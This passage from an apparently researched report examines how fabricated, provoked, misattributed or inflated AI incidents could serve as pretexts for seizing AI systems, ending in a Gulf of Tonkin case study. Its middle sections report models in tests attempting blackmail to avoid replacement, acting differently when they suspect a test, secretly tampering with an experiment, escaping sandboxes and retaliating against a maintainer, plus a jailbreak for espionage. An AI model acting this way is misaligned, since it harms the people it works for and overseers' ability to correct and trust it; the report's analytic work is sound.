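# Staged or exaggerated AI incidents as grounds for seizing control of AI

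## What counts as a staged or exaggerated AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operators did not want. Governments may have to act quickly when one happens, so someone could use a false or exaggerated report of an incident to justify taking control of AI systems, the machines that run them, or the companies that build them.

In an invented example, a government announces one evening that a company's newest AI model has escaped from its test network and is breaking into hospital computers. By midnight, officials with an emergency order have taken over the company's data centres. The records that would show what the model did are on servers there, and nobody outside can see them. Two weeks later, the hospitals are working normally, but the officials still control the data centres.

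The announcement might be true. It might also be a fabrication, the result of a trap somebody set for the model, a human hacking campaign wrongly blamed on AI, or a minor fault described as a catastrophe. An outsider can't tell these cases apart on the first night.

A *model* is the trained program inside an AI product such as a chatbot. Developers train it by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program produces useful output. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, similarly defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns input into output. Weights are computer files, so people can copy or steal them, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Compute* means those chips and the data centres that house them. A *frontier developer* is a company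 that trains the most capable models. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the bill shortly before it became law.

Finally, *loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The term does not cover a model that does something unwelcome but halts when an engineer tells it to.

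### Four kinds of false or misleading incident

An incident is *staged* when someone causes it or makes it up to mislead others about what happened. The intent matters because false reports about AI often start without anyone meaning to mislead.

An *invented* incident never took place. Somebody forges the logs or simply announces that it happened. A story can also be false without anyone meaning to deceive. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a simulation in which an AI-powered drone "killed" its operator, and the story spread widely. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the colonel then said he had misspoken, that the simulation was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run it. Nobody has shown that he meant to deceive, so the incident was false but not staged.

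In a *provoked* incident, someone sets up the conditions for a real AI system to misbehave and hides having done so. An engineer might strip out a model's safeguards, leave stolen passwords within its reach, give it a task it can finish only by breaking in somewhere, and then report the break-in as spontaneous. Safety researchers often set similar traps, a practice called red-teaming, but they disclose them. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can count as a "critical safety incident" only if it happens outside a test designed to draw the deception out.

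Provoked incidents are probably the hardest to expose, because the logs of what the model did would be genuine. An investigator would also need the instructions and permissions that people had given it beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, faced this problem with real incidents. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), its analysts asked what the test prompts had said, because without them it is difficult to separate a model's own conduct from badly written human instructions.

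A *misattributed* incident is a real event, such as a cyberattack run by people, that somebody blames on an AI system acting by itself. If the attackers plant that explanation themselves, the incident is also staged. Establishing who or what caused an incident, known as *attribution*, is hard even for honest specialists. The security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands money to release them. The firm had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that the samples were a university research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET stood by its description of the code and said it had already thought the program was a proof of concept. The example is imperfect because nobody claimed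 that an AI had acted alone, but it shows that a competent firm can have the real program and not know where it came from.

An *exaggerated* incident is a real AI incident whose severity, autonomy or novelty someone overstates. Headlines often do this. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, a blog post for school technology staff, sorted the year's "escaped AI" stories into four kinds. In the first, models had exploited a hole in their test environment. In the second, people had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In the third, coding assistants stayed inside their restricted environment but wrote files that trusted software outside it later ran. The fourth was a controlled study.

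Exaggeration is also easy because "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked for a common, usable definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and did not find adequate support for one in either. The definitions now in circulation are far apart:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, in the passage that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes.
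- The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill that is not law, needs only that a system pursue, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend.
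- SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same list of incidents without that condition.

Suppose a deployed model pursues a goal nobody gave it, switches off a safety check, and stops a minute later when an engineer notices. This counts as a loss-of-control scenario under the Kill Switch bill but falls far short of the Safety Report's definition. An official who announced a "loss of control" could cite the bill's definition in defense and still badly mislead the public.

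### Pretext is a matter of motive

A *pretext* is a stated reason for an action that is not the actor's real reason. The stated facts may still be true. In the data centre example, if the model really did escape and attack hospitals, but the officials had wanted the company's chips for months and used the attack as an opportunity to take them, they used a true incident as a pretext. If someone lower down faked the escape and the officials believed it, the officials acted sincerely on a false claim, and any pretext was the forger's.

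So establishing whether an incident happened doesn't settle whether the people who acted on it did so in good faith. Logs and network records can help show whether the incident happened, but investigators have to judge motive from other evidence, such as when someone drafted the order, what the drafters said to each other, and whether the measures fitted the danger.

People can also use a true incident politically without making it a pretext. A legislator who says openly that an accident shows the need for a new law is giving the real reason, even if the timing is convenient.

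Harsh measures don't show that an incident is a pretext either, because a sincere response to a rogue model could look a lot like a seizure of control. Gruetzemacher's plan for catastrophic cases starts with containment, which targets whatever the AI system needs to run, including data centres, networks and power. Against a system that is deliberately undermining human control, the plan escalates from closer monitoring to denying it compute and, at the extreme, shutting down critical infrastructure. What officials do next may reveal a pretext, because officials who fear a model have reason to cut its power and preserve its weights for investigators, but much less reason to keep it running for their own purposes.

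### What "control of AI" can mean

The word "control" has two meanings here. In "loss of control" it means operators' hold over a machine, while in "taking control of AI" it means power that some people gain at the expense of others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The midnight takeover might restore the government's control of the situation while the company, its customers and the legislature lose some of theirs.

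The most limited step a government can take is to stop a model. The Kill Switch bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to halt a model's operation, cut off its users and shut it down. The company would keep the weights and, after an emergency order, would have to preserve them. The US government has already tried something similar. In June 2026 it gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 90 minutes to take down two models after Amazon warned officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

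*Directing* a model's use means deciding who may run it and for what. A government can do this through contracts, access rules or priority claims on capacity while the company still owns and operates everything. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over this kind of control because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the clash as a dispute over who sets the limits of acceptable use.

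*Taking possession* of weights and compute, as happened in the invented example, goes further because the holder can run the model without the company's consent and remove its safeguards. This requires both the weights and the chips, since someone with only the chips could run only some other model.

*Owning* the company gives a government its staff, contracts and future models, at least on paper, but taking ownership is slow. The Cairo Review's article says that questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law are unresolved, and it places formal seizure at the extreme end of a wide range of government controls. It concludes that the United States is not close to nationalising its AI companies, though a crisis could make that a serious option.

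### From a claim to lasting control

A pretext succeeds only if someone makes the claim, the people it needs to persuade believe it, it triggers a legal power, the people who run the AI systems comply, and the control lasts after the claim is corrected.

The claim is easy to make and hard for outsiders to test. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how far public information could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. It found this partly feasible, but many of the most revealing traces, such as a model's activity records, are privately held. Only the official who signs the order, and perhaps a judge, has to believe the claim, and only for a few days.

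The legal power depends on a *trigger*, the factual finding that a law requires before anyone may use an emergency power. The Kill Switch bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining, in consultation with other officials, that a covered incident had occurred. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. A court could review the order afterwards, but the company would have to comply before any independent test of the facts. Compliance would also involve people outside the developer's own staff, since developers often rent their compute and a cloud company can refuse an order or carry it out.

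The last step separates a passing scandal from a seizure. Corrections can come quickly, as when ESET learned the origin of the ransomware it had found within two days. But a takeover can be faster, and some kinds of control are much harder to undo after a correction than others. A company can restart a model that a government stopped, and a court can slowly give back shares, but nobody can be sure of recalling every copy of a model's weights. New legal powers may also remain even if the alarm that produced them was unfounded. The Cairo Review article on the June order against Anthropic called it "almost secondary" whether the government's concerns were justified, and predicted that the episode would lead to more government authority over AI releases either way.

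### The record as of December 2026

Serious AI incidents do happen. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world case on which to test their methods. Three sets of disclosures followed within six weeks. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the live systems of three outside organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in its own tests had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. IST rated these events Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5, and complained that commentary so far had been either very alarmist or far too dismissive.

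Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. This resembles a provoked incident because people created the conditions for it, but the set-up was a mistake and Anthropic published it. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing doubts about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, but those doubts are not evidence that anyone staged it.

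There is no publicly documented case of anyone using a staged AI incident to take control of AI. The closest recorded example is faked rogue behaviour with much smaller stakes. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in January 2026, and within days the agents seemed to be founding a religion, declaring humanity obsolete and planning a private language. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher traced three of the most viral screenshots and found that two led to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. MIT Technology Review called the site "more puppetry than autonomy," a verdict Schneier (2026) repeated in *On Moltbook*.

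*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimated how often people were steering the agents. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and human intervention makes those intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1.0 suggested human involvement. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0. None of the six viral phenomena examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

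The method is indirect, since a technical fault can also make posting irregular, and the wording of the posts did not correspond to their timing. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The identifiable motives on Moltbook were commercial, mostly selling apps and promoting cryptocurrency.

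## How an AI incident can be invented, provoked, misattributed or inflated

Li had to use the timing of posts by Moltbook's agents to infer who was steering them. Investigators of a more serious AI incident could likewise start out knowing what a model did but not what anyone had told it to do.

### Why AI incidents are hard to reconstruct

The most useful records of an incident usually belong to the company that built or deployed the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator would need after an incident involving an *agent*, a model that acts on its own with tools such as a browser or an email account. It lists logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the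 agent's written reasoning. Governments may also struggle to get this evidence. In crises simulated by RAND, an American research organisation, they depended on whatever the developer chose to share (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

Records also expire. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. But Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the Act doesn't require these logs to cover tool use or changes to an agent's memory. They add that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually might escape notice until the logs are gone.

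Even a complete record of a model's actions can mislead readers who don't know what instructions and permissions the model had, which is why IST's analysts asked for the test prompts. Ezell and colleagues use the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which brought up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025 because of a change to its standing instructions. Someone who saw only the replies could not have known whether the model itself had changed or just its instructions.

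If an investigator reruns an incident and the model behaves well, the original report could still be true, because the same model can act differently in nearly the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run the model sent investors the founder's misleading figure, and in another it refused. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents also pick up tools and outside data as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing.

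Genuine transcripts of models behaving badly are easy to find because safety researchers design tests to produce them. Lynch and colleagues published 240 transcripts from a single scenario. Someone could leave out the description of the set-up and pass off a transcript like these as the record of a real event.

### Inventing an incident

Inventing an AI incident requires only a speaker people believe. An official or executive can announce one without doing any technical work, and the announcement may be the only trace of it.

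A real break-in leaves records with the developer, the cloud company, the network operators and the victims. To back up an invented one, someone would have to forge records in each of those places and make the times and addresses agree. This takes more people, any of whom might talk. An inventor who can keep the records secret avoids this problem, at least for a while.

A person can also invent a rogue AI on a small scale by pretending to be one. A case from February 2026 shows how hard this can be to rule out. An account called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library. When a maintainer rejected it, the account published a 1,100-word attack on him. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that can give a model broad permissions on a computer.

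In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer reported that the account had been publicly active day and night for 59 hours and had posted the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that an agent was running by itself, but the activity couldn't show whether a person had told the agent to retaliate.

The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In a later post, republished by the AI Incident Database (2026), the maintainer put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. Under this report's definitions, a human posing as an AI would be an invented incident, and an attack the operator secretly ordered would be a provoked one.

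These are one victim's estimates, though he considered the case against them with some care. He pointed out that the operator's story could be made up, including the file that supposedly defined the agent's personality, and that nobody outside had activity logs beyond what was on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The operator also said that the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing, which would make any single provider's logs incomplete.

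### Provoking a real model

To provoke an incident, someone needs to control the model's instructions, its permissions and the files it can read. Engineers at the developer can do this, and so can ordinary customers who run an agent.

The best evidence that this can work comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, fully disclosing the set-up. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", an agent that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was moving away from that goal, that a new executive planned to replace it that day with a model that shared the company's new aims, and that the executive was having an affair.

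The researchers also ruled out the peaceful options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any replacement would agree with him. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the scenario implied that nothing else would protect its goal.

Most models attempted blackmail in at least some runs. The researchers then removed the conflict over goals by making the replacement a better model with the same aims. In a control version, they also removed the threat of replacement. The table gives the share of runs in which each of seven models attempted blackmail, with 100 runs per model in the first two versions.

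| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small changes to the prompt's wording also changed the results. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from zero to 12% after a short addition, and a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

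Following the control version, an investigator might expose a provocation by recovering everything the model had been told, removing the pressures one at a time, and seeing whether the misbehaviour stops. This would show what triggered the misbehaviour, but not who introduced the pressure or why. The pressure may not have been staged, since companies do replace software and executives do have affairs.

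A rerun could also make the model look better than it was, because a model in an investigator's laboratory might well suspect a test. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Anthropic warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, so these figures are only suggestive.

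The provoker's preparations are probably a better place to look. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Someone doing this in secret would probably have to experiment too, leaving earlier drafts and failed attempts, some of them in the model provider's records.

A trap that works on one model could easily fail on another, and newer models may need new traps. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, according to Lynch and colleagues, who looked for other failures in 2026. In one of their scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project and secretly tampered with it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. But the researchers had refined the scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap may reflect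 that tailoring as much as differences between the models.

Some headlines about the 2025 experiments left out the artificial set-up. FOX 29's was *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, and VentureBeat led with a blackmail rate of up to 96% against executives. Both articles said further down that the settings were fictional or simulated. Fortune (2025) also reported the set-up, quoting the researchers' statement that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm." The "let humans die" claim came from a separate scenario, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived". Someone who wanted to pass off a provoked incident as spontaneous would only have to hide the kind of set-up that these researchers disclosed.

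### Blaming an AI for what people did

Misattributing an attack to an AI requires a source that people trust to identify the cause, such as a security firm, an AI developer or an intelligence agency. The attack still leaves its usual traces, and if the attackers used a commercial model, the provider may have a record of their requests. If those records show that people chose the targets and approved the steps, the claim that an AI acted alone should fail.

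In the most argued-over case so far, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and steal information. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. The hackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

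Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale." That phrase suggests more independence than the details support. People picked the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Claude did most of the labour, but people made the main decisions, so citing the campaign as an AI attacking on its own initiative would misattribute it.

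Many security specialists were unimpressed and complained mainly that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the traces other organisations would need to check whether the same campaign had hit them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that these might include the tools the attackers used or the computers they worked from. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* and added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf.

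Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had stepped in. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

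Anthropic did reply. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He also said the operation was "not fully automatic" and that people had done the hardest part, building the software framework around Claude. Logan Graham, who runs the company's Frontier Red Team, gave a fuller account under oath in December 2025, in the hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He repeated the 80 to 90% estimate but said the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

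Companies that received the indicators could check whether the intrusions were real. But the indicators wouldn't show how the work was divided between Claude and its operators, so the 80 to 90% figure still depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

Some of the evidence for blaming China is also undisclosed. Graham cited the network the hackers used to disguise themselves, their choice of targets, and the fact that they kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are easy to imitate, though Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested they wanted to be seen. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check Anthropic's attribution, though none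 of this shows that it was wrong.

A RAND exercise found that the choice of culprit can matter more than anything else about an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour crisis game, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

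The game opens after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. After the players discuss what to do, the game jumps forward a week, and they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories.

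Before the answer came, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

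The players regarded these plans as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Whoever supplied the attribution would therefore have strongly influenced the government's response. The players also knew that they were poorly placed to check the attribution, because AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

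They also listed steps worth taking whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. So someone who wanted the government to intervene in data centres might not need to convince anyone that an AI was responsible, because uncertainty about who was to blame could be enough.

The exercise did not test whether players would catch a false AI explanation, because the organisers announced the explanation and it was true within the game. Smith and colleagues also deliberately emphasised loss of control when they designed the scenario.

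### Inflating a real event

Exaggeration needs no special access and takes the least effort, because the facts are already there and someone only has to summarise them badly. It fails when somebody compares the later account with the original and sees the difference.

Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* presented a US Air Force colonel's thought experiment as a test that had actually taken place. In the story, a drone hunting missile sites decided that removing its operator would be more efficient than waiting for permission to attack. The story was believable without a forged record because the colonel, Tucker Hamilton, was the service's chief of AI test and operations.

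The story collapsed because the organisation that would have run the test denied it in a statement to The War Zone. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* reports that Hamilton maintained the outcome was plausible even after withdrawing the story.

The espionage case was exaggerated in smaller ways. In the web summary of its report, Anthropic first said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. CyberScoop wrote at the start of an otherwise sceptical article that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful break-ins.

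Neither mistake looks deliberate, and anyone can catch the second by opening Anthropic's report. If an official made the same mistake while summarising a classified document, the public could not check the summary against the original.

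## The Gulf of Tonkin and Operation Northwoods

In August 1964, US officials told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked American warships on 2 August and again on 4 August. Congress responded by giving President Lyndon Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia. The second attack never happened. The evidence for it included a secret National Security Agency translation of intercepted radio messages. In 2005, the agency finally released its own historian's finding that the translation was wrong.

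Two years before Tonkin, the heads of the American armed forces proposed in writing several ways to fake Cuban attacks. These proposals, known as Operation Northwoods, were never carried out. Neither episode involved AI, but the declassified documents show in unusual detail how a government came to act on a false incident and how some of its officers planned to invent others.

### The real clash on 2 August

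Two secret American programmes overlapped off North Vietnam that summer. US destroyers on the Desoto patrols sailed along the coast carrying a van full of radio-interception equipment. South Vietnamese crews raided the same coast in fast boats under OPLAN 34A, a Defense Department plan. Officials in Washington managed the two separately and did not expect the North Vietnamese to connect them.

On the night of 30 July, raiders shelled two islands. The destroyer USS Maddox then patrolled close to one of them, and on the afternoon of 2 August three torpedo boats chased it. The NSA historian Robert J. Hanyok reconstructs the fight from the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. The Maddox fired first, with three warning shots, although the Johnson administration insisted that the Vietnamese had. The torpedoes missed. Gunfire from the ship and from carrier jets damaged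 the boats and killed four of their sailors, while the only damage to the Maddox was a single bullet hole.

Johnson sent a protest but did not retaliate. The intercepts showed that North Vietnamese headquarters had sent contradictory orders, including one not to fight by day, so McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. He also knew of a likely motive. *Truth About Tonkin* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2008) quotes a tape on which he told Johnson the next morning that the raids had "undoubtedly" led the North Vietnamese to connect the two operations.

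Americans at listening posts had followed the whole engagement. They had heard the North Vietnamese track the ship, order the attack and relay instructions between boats, so they now had a good idea of what an attack sounded like.

### Radar, sonar and Captain Herrick's doubts

On the evening of 4 August, Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warned that North Vietnamese boats were preparing an operation that night against the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. The intercepted message did not name a target, so the Marines had inferred it. The Vietnamese phrase they read as "military operations" can also mean a long march or a voyage.

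Analysts at a Navy post in San Miguel, in the Philippines, took the same message to be about refuelling. They saw nothing urgent in that and sent their version at a lower priority, so it came out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. Two of the boats were torpedo boats damaged on 2 August, and the others were mostly busy trying to salvage them and get them home.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, had only the Marines' warning. The night was dark and stormy, and each ship had one important radar out of action. Radar contacts appeared from every direction, lasted a few sweeps and vanished. One closed at nearly 40 knots and then turned away at 6,200 yards, which officers on the Maddox interpreted as the end of a torpedo run. North Vietnamese tactics called for launching torpedoes from less than 1,000 yards.

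The ships swerved to avoid torpedoes, and with every turn the Maddox's sonar operators heard what they thought were more. Herrick and his officers eventually worked out that the rudders were reflecting the noise of the ships' own propellers. By then the crews believed they had dodged more than two dozen torpedoes, and the Turner Joy had fired over 300 rounds. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who searched the area from low altitude for more than 90 minutes, saw no boats, only "black water and American firepower."

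The crews seem to have been sincere. In a statement three days later, a radarman on the Turner Joy said that he had spent many hours on surface search and judged these to be "definite contacts." The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tonkin Gulf Incidents of 2-4 Aug 1964* reproduces the statement.

Herrick was less sure. Within hours he reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful", blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. About 80 minutes later he wrote that he was certain the original ambush was genuine but could not estimate how many boats had taken part.

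### How the doubts disappeared in one afternoon

It was still the afternoon of 4 August in Washington. The times below come from the Naval Institute's article and an official chronology that the Department of Defense released.

- **1:00 p.m.** Johnson and his advisers decided over lunch to retaliate.
- **1:27 p.m.** Herrick's message expressing doubts arrived.
- **4:08 p.m.** McNamara asked Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp conceded a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike order until they knew more.
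- **5:23 p.m.** Sharp told the Pentagon that a new intercept "pins it down better than anything so far."
- **6:45 p.m.** Johnson told congressional leaders about his decision and said he would ask for a resolution.
- **11:36 p.m.** Johnson announced the air strikes on television.

The decision to retaliate therefore came before the doubts. Herrick's message caused a few hours of hesitation, which ended with one intercept. Johnson, who was running for election, was also in a hurry. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he insisted on acting in time to announce the retaliation that night. He went on air before some of the pilots had reached their targets.

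In the NSA's translation of the intercept, the North Vietnamese said they had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships." Hanyok shows that this translation almost certainly combined two messages, which San Miguel had picked up four minutes apart. One was about shooting at two planes and sacrificing "two comrades," which fits the casualties of 2 August. In the other, the sender described aircraft falling into the sea, probably after seeing American flares and star shells from a distance that night. Hanyok couldn't establish why somebody at the NSA joined the messages and changed the comrades to ships.

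The timing also made it very unlikely that the message reported how the supposed battle had turned out. The Vietnamese radio operator logged it for sending about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the battle was supposedly still going on, and someone had to draft it and encrypt it by hand before that. But the NSA's translation omitted the logging time. Officials in Washington saw that the NSA had issued the translation after the shooting ended and took the message for an after-action report.

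The analysts were unsure which day's fighting the message described. One of the linguists later recalled that they chose 4 August because they had intercepted the message during the reported attack. Hanyok calls this an analytic "coin toss." The translation that reached McNamara and Sharp did not show the analysts' uncertainty.

### What the NSA left out

Hanyok drew on 122 relevant intelligence reports, while the NSA had used only 15 to support the official version. The agency's October 1964 chronology cited six of the 59 reports relevant to 4 August, the only ones that could make North Vietnam look aggressive.

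The omitted reports covered the towing operation and instructions to North Vietnamese vessels to avoid the American ships. They contained none of the radio traffic that had accompanied the attack on 2 August. On 6 August, a North Vietnamese naval station sent a summary of the recent fighting that described 2 and 5 August but did not mention the night of the 4th.

The NSA suggested that other boats, from a base further south, might have carried out the attack. Hanyok calculated that the boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, about 58% above their top speed, to reach the point where the Maddox first detected them.

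On 6 August, two days after Herrick raised his doubts, the NSA still issued a summary stating that North Vietnamese communications "demonstrate irrefutably" that its boats had fought the destroyers. McNamara wanted more proof, so the NSA asked its listening team on the Maddox for any intercept that proved the attack. Within five hours, the team replied that it had none. The reply's timestamp corresponds to the early hours of 7 August in Washington.

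Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution later that day, with two dissenting votes in the Senate. It authorised the president to "take all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Officials had drafted a similar resolution in June but shelved it because Johnson feared it would spoil his moderate image before the election.

Several officials later said they had doubted the attack from the start. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that "we knew it was bum dope" but had instructions to give the facts without commenting on the evidence. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, part of the government's secret history of the war, repeats the official version that confirming evidence of the second attack had arrived before the reprisal. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the NSA gave them material from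 the chronology and withheld the rest.

Hanyok's study appeared in the NSA's classified journal in early 2001. The researcher Matthew Aid requested it in April 2004 and went to the New York Times when he learned that senior officials were trying to block its release, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005). The Times reported that officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence behind the Iraq war. The NSA's online document collection on the incident, *Gulf of Tonkin* (2005), dates the first release to 30 November 2005.

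### Deception, or an error that people defended

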